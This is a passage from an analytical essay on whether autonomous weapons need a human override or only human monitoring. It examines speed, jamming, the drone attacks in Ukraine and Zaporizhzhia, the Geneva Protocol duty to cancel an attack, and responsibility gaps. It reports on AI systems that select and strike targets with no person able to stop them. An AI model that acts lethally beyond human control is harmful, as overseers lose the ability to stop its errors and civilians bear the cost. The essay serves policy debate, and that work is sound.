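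However, an average error rate hides large differences between situations. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war. With that error rate and the other original assumptions, the override would have been worth having even if a missed threat were three times as bad as a wrongful attack. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable rate, but Patriot was plainly operating among many friendly aircraft and few Iraqi missiles.

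The same gun can face both situations in one day. When a ship expects its own helicopters and has no warning of an attack, a large share of the objects the gun picks out may be friendly, so a crew that readily stops it will do little harm. During a missile raid, almost every target is a real threat, and stopping the gun as readily could get the ship hit.

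## The argument for removing the override

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, told a defence forum that a side with a human in the loop would lose. People could still watch what the AI was doing, Kendall said, but "if you try to intervene you are going to lose", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. Those remarks contain much of the case for monitoring only. In full, the argument has five premises:

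1. Some engagements are over before a person can respond.
2. An override that nobody can use in time prevents no harm.
3. Keeping an override has costs.
4. An opponent who does not pay those costs gains an advantage.
5. Control exercised beforehand does the same work as an override.

If all five are true, the person should only monitor.

No official seems to have defended all five together in public, and several who support one of them do not endorse the conclusion. In July 2024 Kendall said that the Air Force would keep its policy of meaningful human control over the use of force, according to Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024). But two years later, after leaving office, Kendall said that the military should "let the AI do it" once it is confident that AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, according to Military Times' *Let the AI do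 it* (2026). This remark is about accuracy, whereas Kendall's 2023 remark was about speed. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the other, because a fast weapon may be inaccurate and an accurate one may leave plenty of time to intervene.

### Engagements too fast for a person

General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, described a swarm of a hundred or more drones flying low and jamming American sensors. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reports that Murray doubted whether a person could choose which drones to shoot first and then make "100 individual engagement decisions". If each decision took 6 seconds, all 100 would take ten minutes.

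Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, uses the example of Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he told senators in May 2026 that it may include interceptors in space that would try to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys. Detection and the interceptor's flight would use some of that time. If detection took 20 seconds and the flight took 60 (both numbers are guesses), 10 seconds would be left for a decision.

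Another reason Michael gave is that the operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what the interceptor is chasing, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. An operator who has only the computer's data would gain little from an extra minute.

The premise is plainly true of some engagements, but the conclusion covers all of them. In a 2020 Army exercise that Murray described, AI found possible targets in satellite images and sent them to artillery batteries in tens of seconds instead of the usual tens of minutes. The Army gained most of the speed even though a person still approved every order.

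Michael answers that nobody can list the fast cases in advance. By his account, Anthropic offered the Pentagon one exception to its ban on fully autonomous weapons for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm, and he refused because the Pentagon couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account. His objection is reasonable for a supplier's contract but much less persuasive for a particular weapon, because its designers know roughly what it will shoot at and how far away it will detect targets, and can decide about the override on that basis.

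Murray would let automation fire on drones and missiles that meet preset criteria, but would want a human involved in the decision whenever the target is a person. That distinction fits the argument about speed fairly well, since the fastest targets usually have nobody aboard. It doesn't help when the computer misidentifies a crewed aircraft as a missile, as Patriot did in 2003.

### Stopping a run of errors

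Even if an override comes too late for one attack, a faulty weapon may attack again. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre argues that a failure could have far greater consequences in an autonomous weapon than in one that needs human consent to attack. In Scharre's most extreme case, quoted by Gizmodo, the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty.

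*Humanity's Final Arms Race* (Common Dreams, 2021) compares this to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gunner can at least break the ammunition belt or point the gun somewhere safe, but the article says autonomous weapons by definition have no such safeguard. That is wrong for a Phalanx in automatic mode, but it would be closer to the truth if the crew could only watch.

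Patriot's errors in 2003 were spread over days. Patriot units shot down two aircraft. South of Najaf, a battery also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission only after three airmen had died, but the order could still protect other aircrews.

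Supporters of removing the override can reasonably reply that the Air Force's order didn't depend on a veto. The order prevented later engagements, and a weapon that a person only monitors can still have an off switch. The premise therefore supports removing vetoes and aborts from very fast weapons, but not deactivation.

How much harm the off switch can prevent depends on how often the weapon makes errors. If it makes one mistake a day, someone has hours to switch it off. If a gun attacks a target every 2 seconds, a person has to be watching with a hand near the switch, much as they would for a veto. An attack drone destroys itself when it attacks, so a run of errors involves many drones. A stop order has to reach the ones already flying, and if they carry no receiver, the operator can only stop launching more.

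### The cost of waiting and the cost of a veto

Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked in an interview with the Center for Public Integrity, "At what point is the human an impediment?" If a weapon needs consent to fire, the human is an impediment from the first shot, whereas a weapon that fires unless someone stops it doesn't have to wait.

Suppose eight missiles come into view together, and the gun must fire on each within 18 seconds. The gun can start at most one new engagement every 2 seconds, and the operator takes 6 seconds to make a decision.

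| Arrangement | First shot | Missiles engaged, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each shot | 6 s | 3 |
| Operator approves all eight together | 6 s | 7 |
| Operator has a veto, and the gun waits 5 s before firing | 5 s | 7 |
| Operator has a veto, and the gun waits 4 s | 4 s | 8 |
| Operator has a veto, and the gun does not wait | 0 s | 8 |

If the operator stays silent, the gun in the last row performs exactly as well as a gun with no override. Kendall's warning about a human in the loop therefore applies to guns that need an operator's consent to fire. The warning about intervening needs a separate defence, because a veto stops a shot only when someone uses it. That warning would hold if most interventions were mistakes.

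A human veto could stop many more correct attacks than wrongful ones. Murray recalled that the Army used to treat a tank gunner as ready for battle after correctly identifying 80% of the vehicles on flash cards, and said that experimental algorithms could reach about 98.8%. Suppose such a gunner vetoes the algorithm whenever they disagree, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 proposed attacks, the algorithm would make about 12 mistakes. The gunner would catch about 10 of them but would also stop about 198 correct attacks. Vetoing every disagreement would be worthwhile only if a wrongful attack were at least about 20 times as bad as a missed one.

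A sensible operator wouldn't object that often, and people and machines probably make different kinds of errors. Defense One (2015) raises the question of how to judge self-driving cars if they cut road deaths by 90% but a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining 10%. An algorithm that beats people on average may still fail in cases that people find easy. An operator who vetoes only in those cases would improve on the algorithm alone. Whether real operators can identify those cases depends mostly on training and outside information.

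A better argument from speed against the veto is that giving the operator time to use it slows the gun. A gun that doesn't wait loses no time, but its operator is often too late to stop it. Making it wait brings back some of the delay of requiring consent. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. In the example, that delay would let one missile through, and that missile may sink the ship. ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems and allow operational commanders to waive the rule, presumably for this reason.

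A weapon does not have to delay firing on every target to give the operator time for a veto. A ship's gun could pause only for objects that are slow or flying away from the ship, when a few seconds matter little. For a drone circling over a parked truck, even a minute's delay may do little harm. The choice between leaving too little time for a veto and waiting dangerously long is therefore hardest to avoid for fast objects heading straight for the defender, which operators have the least reason to spare.

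### Jamming and radio silence

An operator who vetoes a weapon's attacks from a distance needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam. Speed aside, this is the override's most serious drawback, and the war in Ukraine is the best case for examining it.

The usual answer to jamming there still has a person choose the target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, both sides have so far used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target that an operator has chosen. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Smith recalls examining similar systems earlier in 2026, in which a person chose the target and the drone could then complete the strike despite jamming. The operator loses the ability to abort near the end but has already judged the target. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic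 cable, which an enemy can't jam, though the cable limits their range.

Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă that people still make the decision to attack, even as their drones get better at finding and following targets on their own (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026).

Radio works poorly in some places even without enemy interference. Defense One mentions the difficulty of communicating with anything underwater. Michael told the senators that the United States wants autonomous systems to look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz. A machine that only finds mines raises few of these worries, but one that attacked submarines would have the same trouble receiving a stop command.

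An enemy can also use a link to locate whoever is transmitting, and this counts against monitoring more than against the override. A drone has to transmit to send video, but it can receive a stop command without transmitting. The enemy may still locate the transmitter that sends the command. A military that wants its drones to be hard to detect should therefore give up the video first. It could keep a receiver so that commanders can stop the drones when their own troops enter the area or a ceasefire begins, since neither decision requires seeing what the drone sees.

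Unlike radio silence, jamming can block commands to the weapon while its video still gets out, so jamming can be a reason to keep monitoring without an override. The need for radio silence is a reason to have no monitoring either, and the two most discussed cases from the war ended with nobody watching.

### The Ukrainian test and the Zaporizhzhia deaths

The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in 2026 that ten quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar on their own in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." According to Smith, the crew launched the drones towards the battlefield, and the drones then switched to a mode that searched for targets inside a defined area. People later flew other drones over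 the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The main source for this is someone who makes such drones, and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treats it as a manufacturer's claim. The claim may describe the same event as the unconfirmed mid-2024 account of a swarm that cut its own communications.

If the account is accurate, the operators had no override and no means of monitoring. They had planned it that way, so jamming didn't take away a control that the designers meant to provide. The account also doesn't show that the link had to be removed, because piloted drones reached the area afterwards, so some kind of link worked there at least some of the time.

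The military result doesn't look impressive either, with ten drones used for perhaps two soldiers and a truck. One academic thought the attack must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is more effective. A single test with no comparison group is weak evidence for that, but Ukraine apparently didn't repeat the test. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, although officials were discussing looser rules with companies in 2026. Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, requires a person only at the last step, and Small Wars Journal says this requirement applies "for now."

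The Russian case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza reports that the drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged type, flying in a group of about six. None of the group transmitted a radio signal. Investigators who examined wreckage from the attacks found cameras and small Nvidia computers that sell for a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for an operator's link. Ukrainian experts read the terrain images stored on the drone's computer and said the code showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

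In their reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and the drone then chose a target there, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also says that operators directed the aircraft towards a specific location. The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the New York Times article doesn't show the drone that killed the three people. But the newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, and a missing antenna is hard to misinterpret.

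Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. If the investigators are right, Russia's designers gave up both the override and monitoring before launch, and the drone had no link to an operator, so there were no commands for a jammer to block.

It is less clear that an override would have saved anyone. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and the wreckage killed the three people, who were not its target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. A pilot watching the video might have steered over the building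 or brought the drone down somewhere empty, or might have hit the same wall. A veto over the drone's choice of propane tank would have made no difference. Whoever sent it to a petrol station in a city had already accepted a serious risk to civilians, so there is little reason to assume they would have used an override to protect civilians.

The attack is also poor evidence that removing the link gives a military advantage. This drone missed its target, and other AI-equipped drones in the attack failed to explode. Ukraine says Russia has tested them in the city since May, and Russia may well improve them. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

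### Forged commands and scarce operators

An enemy could exploit an override by forging a stop command, disarming the weapon when it is most needed. Guessing a valid command is practically impossible, however, if the weapon accepts only commands with a well-made secret code. A 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tried a million a second for a lifetime would have almost no chance of finding the right one.

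Theft of the secret code is the more realistic danger. Investigators could read the images in the Zaporizhzhia computer because nobody had encrypted them. If an enemy recovered a drone's code as easily, they could stop every other drone that shared it. Designers can limit the damage by giving each drone its own code. They can also build the receiver to accept orders to stop but never orders to attack, so a thief couldn't turn the weapon on someone else. A gun on a ship can avoid most of the problem by receiving the order to stop through a cable from the control panel.

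Removing the override still leaves the weapon open to interference. According to Gizmodo, Scharre worries that enemies will hack autonomous weapons or spoof them by feeding them false signals. An enemy who can fool the weapon's sensors can interfere with it without using the stop command, and the operator may then badly want a way to stop the weapon.

The override's need for staff is harder to avoid. According to The Cipher Brief, Pentagon leaders asked for $55 billion in 2027 for their Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million the year before. The group develops and fields large numbers of drones. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reports experts' view that faster computing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially with swarms.

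Suppose 100 drones each pick out a target every half hour on average, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check one. That makes 2,000 seconds of work every 1,800 seconds, so one operator would fall behind. Two would be busy a little over half the time. But even if the targets turned up at random, about one 20-second period in ten would bring three or more, too many for two operators to check at once. In a real attack, the targets would bunch together much more.

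Removing the override saves no work if someone still has to check each target. Fewer staff are needed only if people watch less closely, for example by following the drones' status or reviewing the recordings the next day. A person who can't intervene can fall behind without affecting the attack, so removing the override does make this reduction possible, but watching less closely gives up most of what careful watching could achieve.

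A military could instead keep one override for the whole group of drones. One person can't check 100 targets in a minute but can order 100 drones to break off, which takes no more staff than monitoring their status. A group override wouldn't prevent a strike on one misidentified truck, but it would help if the drones had gone to the wrong village.

### What is known about rivals

Kendall told Breaking Defense that America's adversaries "won't be bothered by this at all" and would relax their constraints further as the fighting got harder. Hall argues more cautiously in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that potential adversaries might not accept the limits that the United States does and might automate their attacks more completely. According to the NZ Herald, Work suggested while still in office that authoritarian regimes might like autonomous weapons because such weapons concentrate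 power in the hands of a few leaders.

There is now some evidence for these predictions in Russia's case. The Zaporizhzhia drones and the V2U both appear to attack without an operator, and the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones is available through resale markets, though it isn't sold in Russia. So Russia is apparently willing to do without an override, at least on cheap drones in a war it is already fighting. This doesn't show whether it would remove the override from its air defences, where a mistake could destroy its own aircraft.

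The public case about China is much weaker. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) reports that Work said China was ahead in several areas of AI, including access to data, and that the side with the best algorithms would have "a decisive advantage". Michael told the Senate in 2026 that the United States had a six-to-twelve-month lead. Both were talking about AI in general, and a country can have excellent algorithms and still give its operators a veto. One reason Michael gave for saying that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" was "what's possible by the adversary", which refers to what an adversary could do. American intelligence may know of Chinese weapons without overrides, but the officials' public remarks don't show that any are in service.

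Bajak notes that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed an American pledge on the responsible military use of AI by late 2023. This is weak evidence that they don't supervise their weapons, since a government can refuse to sign for many other reasons.

The belief that adversaries might get autonomous weapons could become self-fulfilling. Defense One observes that some governments might want the weapons partly because they hold this belief. A Chinese planner could cite Kendall's speech and the $55 billion request much as American officials cite China. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* criticises the United States and Russia for looking only at the military advantages and ignoring what happens when rivals catch up. Axios adds that speed itself can raise the risk of a conflict escalating out of control.

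A defender of the premise can accept all this and still argue that restraint by one side alone puts that side at a disadvantage. That is probably true of requiring consent, as the three missiles engaged out of eight suggest, but it is less convincing for the veto. If operators wrongly stop 2% of correct shots, an opponent without a veto gains those shots and saves the expense of the link and the staff. But it also carries out the mistaken attacks that operators would have caught, and some of those will hit its own forces. A state with friendly aircraft near its guns therefore has a reason to keep the veto whatever its rivals do.

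Kendall's best evidence for the machine's superiority is his ride in an F-16 that AI flew against an experienced pilot. According to Military Times, he said the AI was as good as the pilot and would beat someone tired or inexperienced. That is a good reason to let software fly the plane in a dogfight, but a person could still forbid it to fire.

### Deciding everything beforehand

If people can choose the target, place and time before the weapon starts, they may not need to intervene later. Militaries already rely on this for ordinary munitions, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. Work's principles for military AI (CNAS, 2021) describe weapons that can complete an attack on their own once a person has fired them. On ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz pointed out that the law requires human responsibility for force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow,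 a radar-guided missile or an autonomous system.

Control in advance can be stricter than control in the moment. A frightened police officer, for example, may break a rule that a robot would follow. Kendall argued that many Americans would rather have a robot than an officer stop their car, because people can program a robot never to shoot, or to shoot only under a specific condition.

The comparison with shells holds only while the situation stays as the commander judged it. Suppose something that would change the decision, such as a bus pulling up, happens at a given place once every ten hours on average. The chance that it happens during a shell's 30-second flight is less than 0.1%, compared with about 5% for a drone that searches for a target for half an hour and about 59% for one that circles for nine hours. Better software may recognise some of these changes, but only those that someone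 thought of before launch.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a jammed drone attacks behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or aimed at, even afterwards. The people who sent it then can't learn whether their instructions were good enough, which makes it harder to improve them for the next flight. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia got their information because some of the drones failed to explode and the Ukrainians collected the wreckage.

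People also had plenty of control over that attack beforehand. Someone chose the petrol station, loaded pictures of the terrain and decided which kinds of object the drone should look for. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". An advocate of advance control could fairly answer that the operators chose badly, and that a rule against attacking petrol stations in cities would have protected those three people better than a veto held by whoever launched the drone.

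## Whether monitoring is enough for law and responsibility

Nobody could have called back the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, even if someone had seen where it was heading. The law of war requires attackers to call off an attack once they know that its target is unlawful, and the main legal argument against weapons that people can monitor but not stop relies on this duty. A moral argument against them is that people cannot be held responsible for deaths they had no power to prevent.

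### The duty to call off an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions attackers must take to protect civilians. Under Article 57(2)(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that" the target is not a military one, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the attack would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. The argument against monitoring only has three premises:

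1. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it is apparent that the target is unlawful.
2. Anyone with that duty must keep the power to carry it out.
3. A person who only monitors a weapon cannot cancel or suspend its attack.

If all three are true, it is unlawful to use a weapon that people can only monitor.

The first premise closely follows the wording of the treaty. The United States never joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, hold that Article 57 reflects customary law, which also binds states that have not joined. Both taught law at the US Naval War College and opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the duty.

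It is less clear who has the duty. The treaty's drafters addressed the neighbouring rules on verifying targets and choosing weapons to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but they did not specify anyone in Article 57(2)(b). The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol applies it mainly to the people who carry out the attack. That reading fits a pilot who arrives over a supposed barracks and sees a school, but it is harder to apply when a weapon picks its own target, because nobody carries out the attack in quite the same sense.

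A weapon cannot take over a person's legal duties. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, states that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". But software can help carry out those obligations. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, a commander might judge that destroying a tank justifies the death of at most one civilian and program the weapon with that limit. If its sensors then detected two civilians beside the tank, the weapon would break off the attack. The commander is still responsible for the limit, and the software can call off an attack only for reasons that someone gave it beforehand.

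The second premise fails in its strong form. If the law allowed attackers to use only weapons they can call back, artillery would be illegal, and no state accepts that. A gunner who learns after firing that a family is in the target house does not break the law by failing to recall the shell. The same seems true of an operator who watches a drone dive on the wrong target and has no command to stop it.

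But if the law stopped there, it would reward ignorance. The duty to cancel begins when the mistake becomes apparent, and monitoring often makes it apparent. A military that removed the override but kept the video would sometimes have people watching an attack they knew to be unlawful. It could avoid this by switching off the video too, because then nobody would see a reason to cancel. The drafters can't have intended that, since Article 57 opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

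The second premise is easier to defend if it requires attackers to keep the power to cancel an attack when they reasonably can. The main legal question then concerns the choice of weapon, and should be put mainly to the people who chose it.

### What "feasible" adds

The word "feasible" appears in the rules on verifying targets and choosing weapons, but not in Article 57(2)(b). The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law includes it in its version of the rule, under which each party must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. Schmitt and Thurnher quote the usual definition, "practicable or practically possible", which takes humanitarian and military considerations into account. An attacker has to accept extra risk only if a reasonable attacker in the same position would.

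Schmitt and Thurnher also derive a stricter rule from the duty to choose the means of attack likely to harm civilians least. An attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would probably do less collateral damage and would be just as likely to succeed without putting its operator at significant risk. They were comparing different kinds of weapon, but the same reasoning should apply to two versions of one drone, with and without a stop command.

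Under the illustrative error rates used earlier, operators with an override would wrongly stop about seven correct attacks for every mistaken one they prevented. If the targets are parked trucks, most of the wrongly stopped attacks can go ahead a few minutes later, so a unit that has weapons with and without an override should use the ones with it. If the targets are missiles heading for a ship, a stopped attack cannot be retried, and a reasonable captain could decline the override. An override can therefore be legally necessary in one situation and optional in another, even at the same error rates.

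This rule has a large gap, because it covers only the weapons that an attacker has readily available. If a state buys only drones without a stop command, its commanders can't choose a version that has one. The Protocol separately requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but Schmitt and Thurnher explain that such a review concerns the weapon itself in its intended use. The reviewers don't decide whether an attacker took feasible precautions, because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. An official who leaves out the override to save money may therefore escape both rules.

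### One shot or the whole mission

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could mean a single shot or a raid that lasts for hours. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to search an area for enemy tanks, and the third drone to strike hits an ambulance.

If each strike is a separate attack, someone has to take precautions for each target. The commander approved a type of target and an area but has not seen any of the vehicles, so the drones' software has to do most of the verifying. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander can make the main judgements once, before launch. This reading fits the view that control in advance is enough.

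However, treating the mission as one attack also makes the duty to suspend last as long as the mission. Once the commander learns about the ambulance, he or she has good reason to think that the other 17 drones may make the same mistake, and must stop them if feasible. It would be inconsistent to approve the mission as one attack and then avoid this duty by counting it as 20. A military that relies on a single approval for the whole mission therefore has a particularly strong reason to keep a group recall.

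The Dutch government has defended what it calls the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, accept that this may work for targets that planners have already located. They object that it is little help when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because the state still owes civilians a duty of care during the search but its agents can no longer act on it.

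Schmitt and Thurnher partly agree. They write that relying on a weapon's settings generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last adjusted them. By this test, a shell raises little concern but a drone that circles for hours raises a lot, so commanders have a legal reason to keep a way to update or recall the drone.

### Answering for what nobody could stop

The moral argument starts from the premise that a person cannot be responsible for an outcome they had no power to prevent. Someone who only monitors a weapon cannot stop its attacks. So if nobody else could stop an attack either, nobody is responsible for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

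Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, used similar reasoning in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It argued that there is "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility" for unlawful acts by fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that somebody always programs the weapon and decides to launch it. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a place where the two are mixed has committed a war crime, and so has a commander who ordered this or who knew about it and did nothing. On their account, the designers are liable only if they built the weapon to commit war crimes.

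This reply fits how people normally think about responsibility. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot steer, but is still responsible for setting out exhausted. The first step of the moral argument is therefore too strong, because a person can be responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it earlier. But the driver is to blame only for taking a risk, and how much blame that deserves depends on what the driver knew when setting out.

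The two sides disagree most about a careful commander whose well-tested weapon makes a bizarre mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the commander could plausibly claim not to have known how the software would behave. The programmers, manufacturers and weapons reviewers could each say they had only a limited role or could not have tested for every situation. War crimes require intent or knowledge, so a court might convict nobody. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the existing system to punish "any recklessness". The gap in criminal responsibility is fairly small if knowingly taking a serious risk is enough for a war crime, as they assume, but much larger if prosecutors have to prove that the commander knew what would happen. International courts have disagreed about which standard applies.

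An override doesn't reliably close this gap. The crew that fired on the British Tornado in 2003 probably consented, yet the causes included poor training, loose software criteria and communications equipment that had not arrived. Because an operator was involved, it was easier to find someone to question, but that did not make the operator the main cause.

A government could promise to compensate every victim, whether or not anyone was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace criminal punishment, because it repairs the damage without condemning the act, as punishment does. That seems right, though automatic compensation would still help victims and give defence ministries a reason to buy more reliable weapons.

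One 2025 defence of out-of-the-loop weapons is that they can extend their user's will. On this view, a person who sends a weapon to do something specific has done that thing, much as an archer has shot whatever the arrow hits. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept something close to this for a salvo of missiles aimed at a particular line of tanks. The missiles may be allocated to individual tanks automatically, but nobody would doubt that the person who fired them chose the targets.

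The comparison works less well as the instructions get vaguer, and it is weakest when the weapon makes a mistake. If a drone mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher and hits it, it has done what its user was trying to avoid. The user may still be to blame for taking that risk, but not for intending the result.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection, which applies even when the weapon works perfectly. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, Sparrow thinks it is deeply disrespectful to kill someone without any person deciding whether they should live or die. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, comparing the weapon to a lion, which shows no disrespect when it hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini find her argument too hasty, because a soldier may be a legal target and still have a life that someone should weigh before taking it.

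A veto does little to answer Sparrow's objection. If the operator doesn't use it because they missed the target on the screen, nobody has decided anything about the person who dies. Anyone convinced by this objection should want a person to approve each attack on people, and will find a supervised weapon only slightly better than one that people can monitor but can't stop.

### Three people watch the same mistake

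Suppose a drone mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher and dives on it. Three operators with the same training watch the same clear video in separate control rooms. The first has a working stop button and 45 seconds to use it, the second has the same button but only one second, and the third has no button.

| Operator | Can answer for | Cannot answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Has a button and 45 seconds | Letting the attack continue after seeing the ambulance | The decision to launch |
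| Has a button and one second | Staying alert, stopping the next attack, reporting that the button works too late | The deaths in the ambulance |
| Has no button | Warning others, preserving the record | The deaths in the ambulance |

The duty to cancel is clearest for the operator who has 45 seconds. If they recognized the ambulance and did nothing, they share responsibility for the deaths. If they missed it near the end of a ten-hour shift, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the shift, since people are known to miss rare events on long watches.

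The operator with one second had time to press the button, as an investigator could truthfully say, but not to find out whether to press it. With the illustrative response times used earlier, which had a median of 6 seconds, an operator would do both within one second about once in 6,000 attempts. The operator could have reliably saved the ambulance only by pressing the button at every target, which would have made the drone useless.

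That operator is no more responsible for the deaths than the one without a button, but is much more likely to get the blame, because the record shows a working control, a trained person and no attempt to intervene. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A real example may be the officer directing the Patriot batteries that shot down an American F-18 in 2003, whom an Army board recommended reprimanding.

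The button also affects the commander's decision to launch. If the operators have no button, the commander knows that launching is the last decision anyone can make, and has to be careful about where to send the drone. If they have 45 seconds to press one, the commander can reasonably count on them to catch some mistakes. If they have only one second, the commander may still count on them and send the drone somewhere riskier, such as a town with ambulances in its streets. A button that the operators can't press in time can therefore make a mistaken attack more likely, as well as lead people to blame the wrong person for it.

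The override button still has some use. After the first mistake, the operator knows that something is wrong and may be able to stop the next attack, and should be held responsible for not trying. A military could keep the button for that purpose while admitting that it doesn't protect the first target.

The operator without a button is still responsible for reporting faults they notice. If they had seen the drone mistake ambulances for launchers on earlier flights and told nobody, they would share the blame for this attack, because they could have helped to prevent it before launch. If they had reported it and the commander had launched anyway, the report would be strong evidence that the commander knew the risk. Monitoring can therefore make it easier to hold someone responsible, even when the operator can't stop the attack.

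### How much control the critics want

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. By that definition, a weapon whose operator has one second to override it would be in the same category as one whose operator has no override button. The definition avoids treating a button as proof of meaningful supervision, but someone must still decide how much supervision is enough.

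The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, takes a stricter position. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by its chair, Sharkey, distinguishes five levels of control. At the highest, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey calls a time-limited veto "unacceptable" and also rejects having software pick one target for a person to approve.

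One of Sharkey's reasons is that an operator under time pressure tends to accept the computer's answer and overlook what is missing from the picture. The guidelines cite Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft as an example of errors caused by having to veto quickly. The Tornado shootdown is a poor example, because the Patriot crew had about a minute and were probably deciding whether to fire. It fits Sharkey's criticism of approval better than the criticism of the veto.

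Sharkey's other reason is legal and doesn't depend on how well operators perform. When there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the law of war presumes that they are. A weapon that fires unless a person objects seems to reverse this, since an operator who is still unsure when time runs out has in effect allowed the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher's partial answer is to program the weapon to hold fire when its calculated uncertainty about a target passes a set level. The operator's silence would then lead to an attack only when the uncertainty was below that level. But that wouldn't have protected the ambulance if the software classified it as a missile launcher with little uncertainty.

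Sharkey thinks that an override matters too. The guidelines require "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack" in addition to a person's deliberate choice of target. Sharkey objects to using a veto in place of that choice. Taken literally, though, the guidelines would rule out a Phalanx in automatic mode, and they make no exception for missile defence.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think this kind of uniform rule goes too far. They defend "meaningful human control", a standard DiNapoli also argued for in 2026, and want people to catch failures, be fairly answerable for crimes, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. By default a person would choose the targets, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Supervision with only a veto might be acceptable for weapons that only defend against objects such as shells and missiles. A weapon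 that nobody can stop would fail their standard unless its area and time were so limited that people had clearly made the targeting decisions themselves.

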